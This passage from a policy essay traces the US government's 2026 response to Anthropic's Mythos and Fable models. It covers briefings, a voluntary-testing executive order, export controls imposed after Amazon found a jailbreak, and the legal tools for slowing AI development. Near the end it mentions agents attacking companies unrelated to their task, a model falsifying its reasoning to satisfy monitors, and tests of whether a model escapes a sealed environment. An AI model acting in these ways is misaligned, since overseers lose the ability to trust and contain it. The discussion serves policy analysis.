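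These criticisms are partly right. The Firefox result does show skill at exploiting known flaws rather than discovering new ones. But *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overstated?*, an essay on the sceptics' arguments, points out that Fort's small models were given a lot of help, including which code to examine and what sort of flaw to look for, which made the flaws much easier to find. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles*, which is more sympathetic to the sceptics, says their tests leave open whether Mythos Preview is better at building working exploits. Anthropic emphasised that ability, and the British test supports it.

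If the sceptics are right about the small models, withholding Mythos Preview would protect people less than Anthropic hoped, because attackers can already download those models, and patching software would be at least as urgent.

### The briefings

Before the announcement, Anthropic briefed senior officials across the government on the model's full offensive and defensive capabilities, according to a company official quoted in the Miami Herald's *Anthropic, Trump officials meet to discuss Mythos access*. The company official said the talks included staff at CAISI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian government networks and critical infrastructure. Nobody has published a record of what Anthropic showed them.

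A briefing didn't guarantee access to the model. Axios' *Scoop: CISA lacks access to Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported on April 21 that CISA still couldn't use Mythos, although the National Security Agency (NSA) could. CISA had lost more than a third of its workforce under the second Trump administration. Its officials had to trust Anthropic's description of the model while the banks and power companies that rely on the agency worried about attacks.

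The warning still reached the top of the government quickly. About a week before the announcement, Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent questioned the heads of leading technology companies about the security of AI models (Varghese, 2026, *Vance, Bessent questioned tech giants on AI security before Anthropic's Mythos release*). Vance had become increasingly concerned after a White House briefing on Mythos, according to TheWrap's *JD Vance Holds AI Wake-Up Call With Tech CEOs*. In February 2025, he had told a Paris summit that "hand-wringing about safety" wouldn't win the AI future and suggested that companies asking for regulation might want to crush their competitors.

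On April 7, the day of the announcement, Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, summoned the heads of the largest American banks to the Treasury. Those called included the chief executives of Citigroup, Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, Wells Fargo and Goldman Sachs, according to Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic's New AI* (2026). Bessent and Powell urged the banks to use the model to find weaknesses in their systems. Some people familiar with the meeting thought Powell's presence showed that the concern was about the whole financial system, not the administration's quarrel with Anthropic.

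The Pentagon had declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the military use its models for all lawful purposes, and the two were in court. Yet on April 17 Bessent and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, met Amodei. Axios' *Scoop: Bessent and Wiles met Anthropic's Amodei in sign of thaw* reported that the White House and Anthropic tried to keep the Pentagon dispute separate and discuss how other departments could work with Mythos Preview. One official complained that Anthropic was using "this Mythos cyber weapon to find friendly ears in the government", and said it was succeeding.

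### From talk of approval to a cancelled signing

By early May the administration was considering rules it would have dismissed a year earlier. Platformer quotes a New York Times report of May 4 that officials were discussing a formal government review of new models. Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* reported a separate plan to require the Pentagon to test any model before federal, state or local governments used it. Some officials wanted the government to see new models first but not to be able to block them, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand*.

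On May 5, CAISI announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. The next day Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, said future models should reach the public only after "they've been proven safe — just like an FDA drug". Goldman (2026), in *Trump's AI policy team came into office opposing everything Biden did*, observed that the administration was close to adopting many of its predecessor's policies. The drug comparison annoyed some of Hassett's colleagues. According to *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026), Wiles responded on social media that the president was not in the business of "picking winners and losers".

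The order Trump planned to sign on May 21 was much milder than drug approval. Developers could choose to give the government up to 90 days of early access to their most capable models. Cai (2026) found in *Read Trump's unsigned AI executive order* that the leaked draft already ruled out any mandatory licence or approval. Anthropic and OpenAI had both indicated that they supported the order.

The White House called off the ceremony about three hours before it was due to start, when some executives were already flying to Washington. Trump told reporters that he disliked parts of the draft and didn't want to do anything that would get in the way of America's lead over China. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) describes the draft as about as mild as a serious government response could be.

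David Sacks had called Trump that morning. Sacks had taken part in a review of the order that week, and officials thought he was generally happy with it, according to *Trump yanked AI order after David Sacks raised industry concerns* (Cai, Haslett and Wendler, 2026). But the night before the signing, he began to warn that voluntary reviews might one day become mandatory. He told Trump that companies were already cooperating and that government reviews would slow innovation. A White House official said Sacks made the call without telling even his own staff and "derailed it".

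It is less clear who else intervened in time. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) reported that Elon Musk and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, also spoke to Trump between Wednesday night and Thursday morning. According to *Who killed Trump's AI order?* (Pigman, 2026), Musk and Meta both said those conversations took place only after Trump had decided. Semafor's *Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg derail Trump AI order* adds that opponents of the order found allies at the National Economic Council and among the vice president's staff, although Hassett ran the council and Mythos had alarmed Vance.

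Four people familiar with the planning also told Cai and colleagues that the delay was partly because several leading chief executives couldn't attend on such short notice.

### The order of June 2

Wiles, Bessent and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, revived the order over the next twelve days. WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order* reports that executives at several of the largest AI companies helped by telling the administration that it couldn't put off a decision forever because their models were only getting more powerful. Trump agreed on the evening of June 1, after a meeting that Sacks joined by phone, because he felt there was enough industry support for a 30-day period. He signed the order the next day without a ceremony.

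The text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), told agencies to do four main things:

- strengthen the government's own computer systems;
- set up a clearinghouse, led by the Treasury, where companies and agencies coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of patches;
- develop a classified test of AI models' hacking ability, with the director of the NSA deciding which count as "covered frontier models";
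- design a voluntary framework through which developers can give the government access to covered models.

The access lasts for up to 30 days before the developer plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". Much of the press coverage described this as 30 days before public release, but a model like Mythos Preview, which went to selected partners first, could be released publicly much later or never. Under Section 3(c), nothing in that part of the order authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing models.

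The order therefore gave nobody the power to delay a model. It also covered only hacking. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon, or that tried to escape its developer's control, wouldn't be covered unless it was also very good at hacking.

| | Stronger ideas under discussion | Draft of May 21 | Order of June 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participation | Some officials wanted to require it | Voluntary | Voluntary |
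| Early access for the government | Formal review of new models | Up to 90 days | Up to 30 days |
| Approval before release | Hassett's comparison with drug approval | Ruled out | Ruled out |
| Who decides which models count | Commerce and the intelligence agencies competed for the testing role | NSA | NSA |

The last-minute lobbying removed 60 days of early access and delayed the order by 12 days. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a comparison of the two versions by the lobbying firm BGR, found only one other notable change, which gave the Secretary of Commerce a formal place in the consultations. Sean Cooksey, a former counsel to Vance who works at BGR, concluded that Sacks had "lost the war", though he had perhaps won the battle over the delay.

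This underestimates Sacks's influence if he had already weakened the order before May 21. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* reports that Sacks and Hassett's deputy, Ryan Baasch, pushed for the language against licensing, and that Sacks secured a voluntary framework when others wanted a mandatory one. The leaked draft already contained both provisions. If the report is right, opponents had won their most important concessions before anyone outside the government saw the text, and Sacks's phone call settled a smaller matter.

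The change from 90 to 30 days was a smaller matter, but still important for anyone who wants to slow AI development. Sacks called it a "game changer" because companies could now take part "without delaying new model releases", as quoted in NewsBusters' *Sacks Sets Record Straight* (2026). This removed the order's one likely effect on speed. He also said that everyone had agreed to apply the order only to models that were a big step up in hacking ability, although the order's text lets the NSA set that threshold.

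A shorter period was also more practical. Frazier and Rozenshtein cite a recent three-month stretch in which companies released six models. At that rate, the government would have been testing about six models at once if it kept each for 90 days, and two if it kept each for 30. CAISI's staff might have struggled with six. But 30 days is a short time for repairing software. Maintainers had patched fewer than 1 percent of Mythos Preview's findings after about a month of work.

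Critics attacked the order both for doing too little and for giving officials too much power. Senator Bernie Sanders said it "does almost nothing to protect Americans", while Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, thought its "voluntarism" was a fiction that would help officials exert control over AI (Lennett, 2026, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*). Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute feared that officials could use the NSA's discretion against companies they were fighting with, such as Anthropic (O'Brien, 2026, *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one*). His fear looked reasonable later in June, when the government put export controls on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

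### What caused the change

The private briefings almost certainly had some effect of their own. Vance and Bessent were questioning chief executives a week before the public heard of Mythos Preview, and the bank meeting took place on the day of the announcement, too early for public alarm to have prompted it. Vance was also hard to convince, given what he had said in Paris. The briefings may only have sped up a reaction the announcement would have caused anyway, but they got the attention of people who distrusted both AI regulation and Anthropic.

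Mythos had much less to do with the testing agreements of May 5. CAISI's agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic dated from August 2024, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*, and the new ones built on earlier partnerships. One of Axios' sources said the plan for Pentagon testing was also being developed before Mythos appeared. Mythos probably made both more urgent. The executive order is the most closely connected to Mythos, since news reports consistently trace it to the model, but its main idea, voluntary early access, extended what CAISI was already doing.

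OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also contributed. By early May it roughly matched Mythos Preview at hacking, which showed how short Anthropic's lead had been and meant officials could no longer treat the danger as a single company's problem or sales pitch. Sceptics, however, cited GPT-5.5's similar scores as evidence that Anthropic had exaggerated, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026).

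Kahn reports that the White House blocked Anthropic from giving more companies access to Mythos Preview but didn't scrutinise OpenAI's expansion of access to GPT-5.5 in the same way. If officials had been responding only to what the models could do, they would have treated both expansions similarly. Anthropic's louder warning may explain the difference, as may its bad relations with the administration.

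Internal politics then determined how much of the alarm became policy. Bessent took the risk seriously and had Wiles's support. In a poll by the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group concerned about extreme risks from AI, 79 percent of Republican voters also wanted the government to test models before release. More than 60 of Trump's prominent supporters, including his former adviser Steve Bannon, had signed a letter asking for testing and approval. But Sacks could reach the president directly, and Trump was already reluctant to regulate AI. *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, an analysis by two researchers at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, concludes that Mythos did very little to change the administration's overall approach.

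Sacks's argument is a particular problem for a developer that pauses first and asks for rules afterwards. He accepted that the concerns about Mythos were legitimate, but said that approvals before release were "solving a problem that didn't really exist", because Anthropic and other companies were already keeping such models from the public. The pause was supposed to prove the danger, but it also let him argue that companies could be trusted to restrain themselves. Anthropic could have answered that a less careful company might release the next such model. But in April it was asking officials to help defenders, which gave them no reason to restrain other companies.

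Nobody asked Trump to slow AI development that spring, so it is not known whether he would have refused. Clark and Favaro's post about an option to pause came out two days after he signed the order. Even the voluntary programme nearly failed when he cancelled the first signing because he feared losing ground to China, and a limit on the speed of AI development would have made that fear much stronger.

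## When officials respond by restricting, taking or racing

Officials who believe a model is dangerous can respond in ways other than slowing the whole field. They can restrict the company whose model alarmed them, take the capability for their own armed forces and spies, or push their country's developers to go faster, as the American government did after scientists warned it about an atomic bomb. In June 2026 the US government made Anthropic withdraw a model as a threat to national security, about a week after a newspaper reported that a US intelligence agency was using a closely related model to attack computers.

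### The shutdown of Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on June 9, 2026, two months after withholding Claude Mythos Preview. Fable 5 has the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which went only to vetted organisations for defensive work, but Fable 5 has much stronger safeguards against hacking. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), testers from the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private groups had spent thousands of hours in total helping to attack those safeguards. None found a universal jailbreak, a way around the safeguards that works for a wide range of dangerous tasks.

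Amazon researchers found a narrower jailbreak within days and told Anthropic. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials on June 11 during a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did the same day. Jassy added that the hacking abilities of every developer's frontier models worried him. *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026) reports that at least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning.

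The next day, June 12, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called Amodei on President Trump's instructions. His department's letter, which arrived at 5:21 p.m., required Anthropic to get government approval before any foreign national anywhere could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. US export rules count giving a technology to a foreigner inside the country as exporting it, so the order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, and by about 10 p.m. it had shut off both models for everyone. Amodei called Lutnick back when he realised what the letter would do, and Lutnick replied that taking the models offline was the goal, according to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026).

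Security experts objected almost immediately. Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer of Facebook, led an open letter that had more than 40 signatories by that Sunday evening and later passed 100, SC Media reported. The signatories argued that the order took the best tools away from defenders, and that attackers could get the same help from OpenAI's GPT-5.5, older Claude models or the Chinese model Kimi 2.7 (Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026)). They also wanted the government to make rules through a democratic process, give companies time to fix problems and restrict no more than public safety requires (Defense One's *Industry and academia call on administration to free Anthropic’s AI model* (2026)).

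Anthropic sent engineers to Washington that weekend. On June 26 the government let a group of American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on June 30 it lifted the controls. Fable 5 came back on July 1 with a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that in more than 99 percent of cases the classifier stops the technique Amazon reported, but that it also blocks harmless requests from programmers more often.

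### What officials had checked

Everyone agrees that the jailbreak got something past the safeguards. They disagree about whether it gave anyone a dangerous ability they couldn't get elsewhere.

According to Politico's *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026), a White House official said the NSA had looked at Amazon's findings and officials felt they had "proof". Another official later told Axios that the government had run its own tests once it was clear that the problem needed attention, which could mean before or after the order. Officials therefore seem to have done more than take Jassy's word for it. But proof that a safeguard failed is weak evidence of how much uplift an attacker would get.

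Anthropic tested how much Fable 5 added to what weaker models could already do, though it published the full results only after the order. The weaker models could identify the same software flaws. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and all eight other models Anthropic tried could do the same, including its much less capable Haiku 4.5. Anthropic obviously wanted this result, but most of those models were on sale, so anyone with Amazon's report could repeat the test. Katie Moussouris, a security expert, told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report's contents, though she had signed the open letter and it was Anthropic that had shown her the report.

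The government's account is mostly about Anthropic's attitude. A senior official accused the company of "recklessness", and several sources said the government had made clear that the release would be the first test of Trump's June executive order (Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026)). David Sacks said Amodei had refused to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model. People close to Anthropic deny that it refused to fix anything. They say the company told officials several times about the planned release and they raised no objection, then gave it 90 minutes to take the models down and no details of the threat. In the Politico account, Amodei asked for more time and information and made no commitment to withdraw the model. Both sides' descriptions fit that account fairly well, because asking for evidence looks responsible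 to a company's engineers but looks like stalling to an official who thinks an attack could come that night.

The best argument for the government relies on Anthropic's own judgement that Fable 5 was too dangerous to release without safeguards. If people could easily get around those safeguards, the model was a foreseeable threat to national security, as the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* points out. Officials couldn't know in one afternoon whether a narrow jailbreak would lead to a broader one.

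But officials reportedly also wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass, and no developer knows how to build those. Anthropic said that withdrawing models over narrow jailbreaks "would essentially halt all new model deployments" if the government applied the rule to every developer. Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser who called the order "cartoonish", speculated that some people who want a wider slowdown would welcome it, perhaps including Anthropic's own employees (Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*).

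Amazon's warning may also have only triggered controls that some officials already wanted. Herrera and Nolan recount a Washington Post report that the NSA had wanted emergency export controls even before Fable 5 came out. Anthropic had won approval to give 111 organisations access to Mythos, then told officials that it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of having ties to China. In *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, Albergotti (2026) reports that, according to a person familiar with the matter, the order was partly a response to suspicions that a China-linked group had used Mythos. Anthropic said the White House hadn't raised this in their talks about the jailbreak and the controls, and nobody has published the evidence for these suspicions. Officials may therefore use a company's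 evidence of one danger to act on another.

### A warning about every model and an order against one company

Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, so it had a lot to lose from a warning that took Anthropic's best product off the market. That makes the warning more believable, but only if Jassy expected such a drastic response, and he may not have. Amazon also develops its own models and sells cloud services to governments, which gives it reasons to seem vigilant. One of Politico's sources said the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model (Nolan, 2026, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*). If so, Jassy was mostly responding to that request.

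Jassy expressed concern about every frontier model, but the government restricted only two, both from one company. An administration official explained that no other model exceeded the bar Mythos had set, which is hard to reconcile with GPT-5.5's similar skill at hacking.

This is a discouraging precedent for a developer that wants limits on everyone. Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher, thought Anthropic had brought the order on itself. When a company describes its product as a munition, he wrote, "eventually a government takes you at your word". Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress warned that the order could discourage developers from being open with the government about their models. That would undermine the plan's first step, which depends on developers showing officials the evidence.

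A leading developer that has already paused its releases has less to fear, because the government can't take an unreleased model off the market. But an order like the one in June would still stop its foreign researchers from using the model, so it would lose part of its workforce while its rivals kept theirs. Jimmy Goodrich, a University of California expert on technology policy, complained that the June order barred even Canadian and British employees of Anthropic from research and development (The Straits Times' *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government’s crackdown* (2026)).

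The order did slow other companies a little. By early July OpenAI had put its GPT-5.6 model on hold and was in daily technical talks with the government about releasing it. An official said any future model at Mythos's level would have to go through the administration first, and one person familiar with the matter called this a "de-facto licensing regime". The Center for AI Safety suggested that a government willing to block models good at hacking might also forbid companies to fully automate AI development. This is the most hopeful reading for supporters of the plan, because the government found a way to restrain developers less than two weeks after Trump signed an order that ruled out mandatory licences.

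But the June order restricted who could use two models, and Anthropic remained free to train the next one. Charlie Bullock of LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the order was also "on very shaky legal ground", because Congress hadn't written those powers for AI models that people use over the internet. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026), a commentary in Foreign Policy In Focus, concludes from the quick reversal that such a restriction is hard to sustain while similar capabilities are available elsewhere. A limit on every American developer would be easier to defend against that objection, though foreign models would still weaken the case for it.

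### The pull toward use

When the government first imposed the controls, an official told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own national security systems, perhaps within a few weeks. On that view, the danger would pass once the state had protected itself, even if the model's safeguards stayed the same. The way access returned is consistent with this, because the government was partly deciding who would have the capability first. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that more than 100 American companies and federal agencies got Mythos 5 back before anyone else got either model.

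The NSA was also carrying out cyberattacks with Mythos, the Financial Times reported in early June, according to Miami Herald's *The White House asks Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 days after release*. An agency can use a weapon and try to keep it from others without contradiction. But an agency that depends on a model has a reason to want the next version, so it may support strict limits on who gets the model while opposing limits on how fast developers improve it.

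The NSA belongs to the Defense Department, which in early March had declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a designation no American company had received before. The Pentagon wanted the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose, while Anthropic wanted exceptions for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. When they couldn't agree, Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, and the Pentagon then banned them from military use and from contractors' work on its projects.

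Courts have disagreed about the designation. In August a federal court in California ruled that a parallel designation, under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On September 25 a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026). Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case.

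The majority's reasoning creates a problem for any developer that wants to restrain its own model. The developer needs to be able to refuse some uses, change the safeguards and cut off access, but a military customer can reasonably worry that a supplier could do those things in the middle of a war. The more control a developer keeps over its model for safety, the more the armed forces may want a version that the developer can't control.

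The designation also gave officials who dealt with Anthropic a formal reason to distrust it, and gave everyone else reason to question the officials' motives for the June order. Sacks insisted that the order was unrelated to the designation, but Ball couldn't tell whether the government was punishing Anthropic or was sincerely alarmed. Even so, Anthropic kept some access to the government. Bessent and Wiles continued to work with it, probably because they wanted its models' capabilities.

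### The cryptography request

In early December 2026, the New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research, according to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports*. Any further work would go to a small team coordinating with the agency. Cryptography is the mathematics that keeps bank transfers, private messages and military communications secret. The companies had told the government about weaknesses they had found, and they say these pose no immediate threat to the public.

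Two competing developers privately warned a government about a dangerous capability, and the NSA responded by asking both to slow down, which is close to the plan's intended outcome. But the NSA breaks other countries' codes as well as protecting American ones. A pause would give people time to replace weak encryption, and it would also leave the agency among the few that knew where the weaknesses were. Outsiders can't tell how much each purpose mattered in the request.

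The companies did not announce a pause. In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, published on December 5, they said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks. A company that has asked for limits on the whole industry will find it harder to keep asking if it refuses a limit on one field of research. But it can fairly say that it asked for public rules that bind everyone, which are different from a spy agency's private request to two companies.

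The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argued in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (December 2026) that researchers should disclose such findings carefully but keep working. She wrote that nobody can assume the discoveries will stay inside one country or a few companies. If she is right, a pause by two American companies would mostly delay the researchers trying to repair the encryption. Her argument is weaker for work whose main use is attack, though in cryptography researchers usually have to find a weakness before they can fix it.

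### The valley of doom

One essay describes a "valley of doom", the stage at which a government is only partly aware of what AI can do. It argues that this stage is more dangerous than ignorance or full understanding, because partly aware officials favour racing. They have seen that AI could bring enormous power, but they haven't accepted that it could escape their control.

The RAND game introduced earlier can illustrate this with two governments instead of two companies. As before, the loser of the race gets B = 2, and a government that holds back while its rival races has a one-in-four chance of being first. Suppose also that running a crash programme lowers a government's payoff by 1. A government's gain from racing then depends on its estimates of the prize (A) and the added risk of catastrophe (c). The values are invented.

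| What officials believe about AI | A | c | Gain from racing if the rival holds back | Gain from racing if the rival races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It is an ordinary technology | 4 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| It is a powerful weapon | 18 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| It is a powerful weapon that nobody can reliably control | 18 | 6 | −3 | 3 |

Officials in the second row race whatever the rival does. A demonstration of hacking could easily do harm by moving a government from the first row to the second. Officials in the third row hold back only if they expect the rival to do the same. If they think the rival is racing anyway, they race too, because in this model the catastrophe is just as likely with one racer as with two. They would hold back even from a racing rival if a second racer added more than 3 to the expected harm. So better information about the danger gets a government out of the valley only if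 the government also has some assurance that its rival will hold back, or thinks that its own racing would add a lot to the expected harm.

The usual reply is that governments will learn what AI could gain them with or without a briefing, because officials read the news, buy the products and hear from companies that want contracts. A developer that keeps quiet loses its chance to explain the risk as well. This argument is persuasive for capabilities that are about to become public, but much less so for a model that rivals won't match for a year, because a briefing could then start a government programme a year early.

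Another reply is that uninformed governments race too. Vance dismissed safety worries in Paris more than a year before his Mythos briefing, which left him more concerned. The US already had a policy of spreading American AI around the world. The June order went so strongly against this policy that Ball told Axios the strategy behind the policy was "no longer relevant" to decision makers (Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026)). In this case, learning more made some officials more cautious.

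But they had mostly learned about hacking, which belongs in the second row of the table. They responded with patches, testing and restrictions on access, none of which is a limit on how fast AI improves. Trump was still worried about losing ground to China, and even critics of the June order cited the race. Stamos called it "absolutely foolish" to shut down America's best models while China was stockpiling software flaws. No public evidence shows that the Mythos briefings started a crash programme, but they didn't persuade the government to give up the race either.

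### Making limits the likelier response

A developer is more likely to get the response it wants if it asks for something specific. In April Anthropic asked the government to help defenders, and the government did. No published account describes Jassy asking for a particular rule in June, and officials used export controls, a power they already had. A developer that wants a wider slowdown should bring a draft rule that applies to every company whose models pass the same test, covers training as well as release, and states what would end it. Otherwise, officials will find it easiest to restrict the model brought to their attention.

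The company should also run the same tests on its rivals' models before the meeting. Anthropic's comparison with eight other models was probably its best argument against being singled out, but the full results came too late to prevent the order. The results can show officials how long they have before someone catches up if the other models fail, or that restricting one company won't remove the danger if they pass.

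The hardest part is persuading officials that the state couldn't control the system either. Evidence that a company lost control of its model may only convince them that the company is careless and the army would do better. A test would be more convincing if the government's own engineers built the sealed environment and tried to keep the model inside it. Officials couldn't then blame an escape on the developer's security. If the engineers did contain the model, the developer's case would be weaker, and the developer should be prepared to admit that.

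Even a successful escape might not deter an intelligence agency, which may accept a hacking tool that disobeys its operators once in a thousand uses. Failures that would hurt the agency itself are more likely to matter. OpenAI's agents attacked companies that had nothing to do with their task, and a military version that did the same could attack an ally or start a conflict nobody had ordered. A model that falsifies its reasoning to satisfy its monitors is also a poor choice for a spy agency, which has to trust the model's reports.

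Who attends the briefing also matters. Officials responsible for banks, hospitals and power grids gain little from a new way to attack those systems, so they are likely to support a limit. A developer can't avoid the NSA, given the agency's role under the June executive order, but it can make sure other agencies understand the evidence too.

Developers and officials can also agree in advance how to respond when a safeguard fails. After the shutdown, Anthropic began drafting a scale for this with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Jailbreaks would be scored by how far they take an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack they help with, how easily someone could turn them into a real attack and how easily others could find them. Anthropic says Amazon's finding would have scored very low on the first measure. Officials with such a scale would have more options than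 ignoring a report or shutting a model down, though they might reasonably want someone other than the companies to do the scoring.

The company's own behaviour under pressure also matters. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the export controls "would have never happened" if Anthropic had moved to fix the jailbreak or pause access. Anthropic may have been right that the danger was minor, but eight days before the order it had said publicly that developers should have the option to pause. Voluntarily withdrawing the model for a few days while the NSA checked Amazon's report would have been expensive, but it would have made that position much more credible.

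## How fast a government can act

Officials who decide to slow AI development still need the legal power to do it, and in the United States the quickest powers are badly suited to the task. The export controls of June 2026 shut off two of Anthropic's models within hours but left the company free to train the next one. Congress could limit training at every American company, but it normally takes months or years to pass a law. The table lists the main instruments, roughly from fastest to slowest.

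| Instrument | Who can use it | How long it takes | Can it limit training? | What can end it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informal pressure | Any senior official | Hours or days | Yes, if the company agrees | The company's refusal |
| Export-control directive | Commerce Department | Three days after Fable 5's release in June 2026 | Only by excluding foreign staff | Commerce or a court |
| Emergency economic powers | President | Can be immediate | Doubtful without a foreign connection | The president, Congress or a court |
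| Defense Production Act | President | Can be immediate | Perhaps, by redirecting computing power | The president, Congress or a court |
| Executive order | President | 56 days for the June 2026 order | Only by using powers in existing laws | The next president or a court |
| Agency rule | An agency that Congress has authorised | Often one to two years | Yes, if the agency's statute covers training | A new rule, Congress or a court |
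| Statute | Congress and the president | Days in a crisis, usually months or years | Yes | A later statute or a court |

### Pressure and export controls

An official can telephone a company and ask it to stop. The request needs no legal basis, so it can cover anything, including training. A company that wants government contracts or goodwill may agree, but it can also refuse. The NSA reportedly asked Anthropic and OpenAI to pause cryptography research, and neither announced a pause. If the official makes threats, the company may have a case in court, because the Supreme Court ruled in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024) that officials can't use their regulatory power to coerce others into suppressing speech. The bigger weakness for a wider slowdown is that nobody else can check a private request, so a company that stops training after a phone call can't tell whether its rivals got the same call.

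Export controls are nearly as quick and have legal force. The Commerce Department can send a company an "is informed" letter, a private notice that it now needs a licence for a particular export. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), these letters take effect at once, without a draft or a public comment period. The legal publication Just Security reports that Commerce has used them fairly regularly against sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China.

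It is unclear whether the June letter to Anthropic was legal. Giving a foreigner access counts as an export only if the company "releases" controlled technology, and someone who sends a prompt to Fable 5 never sees its weights or source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that Commerce said in 2016 that potential access to a technology isn't a release, and that it has treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules. The letter also relied on a regulation about military intelligence in a few listed countries, including Russia and China, yet the letter covered foreigners from every country. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to people who use American technology over the internet. Its passage suggests that many lawmakers thought existing law didn't go that far. The bill was still pending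 in late June, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

Commerce could reply that access to a model amounts to a release, because a foreign laboratory can ask it huge numbers of questions and train its own model on the answers. But export rules don't treat giving a compiled program to a foreigner in the United States as an export, even though an engineer can, with much effort, reconstruct the source code from it. Rozenshtein thinks the weights are the clearest case for control. Controlling them would affect foreign employees, perhaps including some of those needed to fix the problem, but not ordinary users, since the weights never leave Anthropic's servers.

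The company Legion Legaltech sued over the directive on June 23, and Commerce withdrew it a week later, 18 days after issuing it, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Directive to suspend access to Anthropic models Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Officials can therefore achieve a lot with a legally doubtful power if they need it for only a few weeks, because courts may not rule in that time. Courts would have plenty of time to rule on a slowdown that has to last a year or two.

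### Emergency powers

The AI Futures Project claims that the government could slow American companies with almost no preparation. This depends on laws that give the president broad emergency powers. One reader of the project's proposals objected that no existing law mentions training runs or capability limits, so the government would have to stretch a law written for something else.

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets a president who has declared a national emergency block transactions in which foreigners have an interest. The Treasury has used it to stop companies providing some cloud services to Russia. A similar order could cut off foreign users of a dangerous model, although the act protects "informational materials", which might include a model's answers. The act is a poor basis for telling an American company to stop training a model in Texas. The Supreme Court also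 held by six votes to three in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that the act doesn't authorise tariffs. The reader expected courts to be just as sceptical here, since no president has used such a law to control how fast a technology develops.

The 1950 Defense Production Act is more promising because it deals with domestic industry. It lets the president put government orders ahead of private contracts and allocate materials, services and facilities for national defence. *Governing AI R&D*, a 2025 legal analysis by Mark and Scher, concludes that a generous reading might let the president make cloud companies favour customers the government has vetted, or serve only those customers. It might also let him demand reports on large training runs. But Congress wrote the law to secure supplies rather than restrict them. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) suggests that the government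 might be able to go much further and use the act to bring AI development into a single state project.

A president could stay closer to the law's purpose by buying computing time. If the government placed priority orders for a third of a company's chips and used them to test models or repair software, the company would have a third less for training. The orders would slow every developer that received one, and officials could defend them as procurement. They would be very expensive, though, and a government that controlled that many chips might be tempted to use them for its own models.

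Another reader thought the legal argument missed the point, because the executive branch had already been ordering AI companies around without clear authority. If officials believed that a company was building an uncontrollable weapon, they would stop the company first and argue about the statute later. That is probably true of an emergency lasting days. But a company losing billions of dollars has a strong reason to sue, and its rivals, at home and in China, have little reason to plan around a slowdown that a judge might end next month.

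### Executive orders and agency rules

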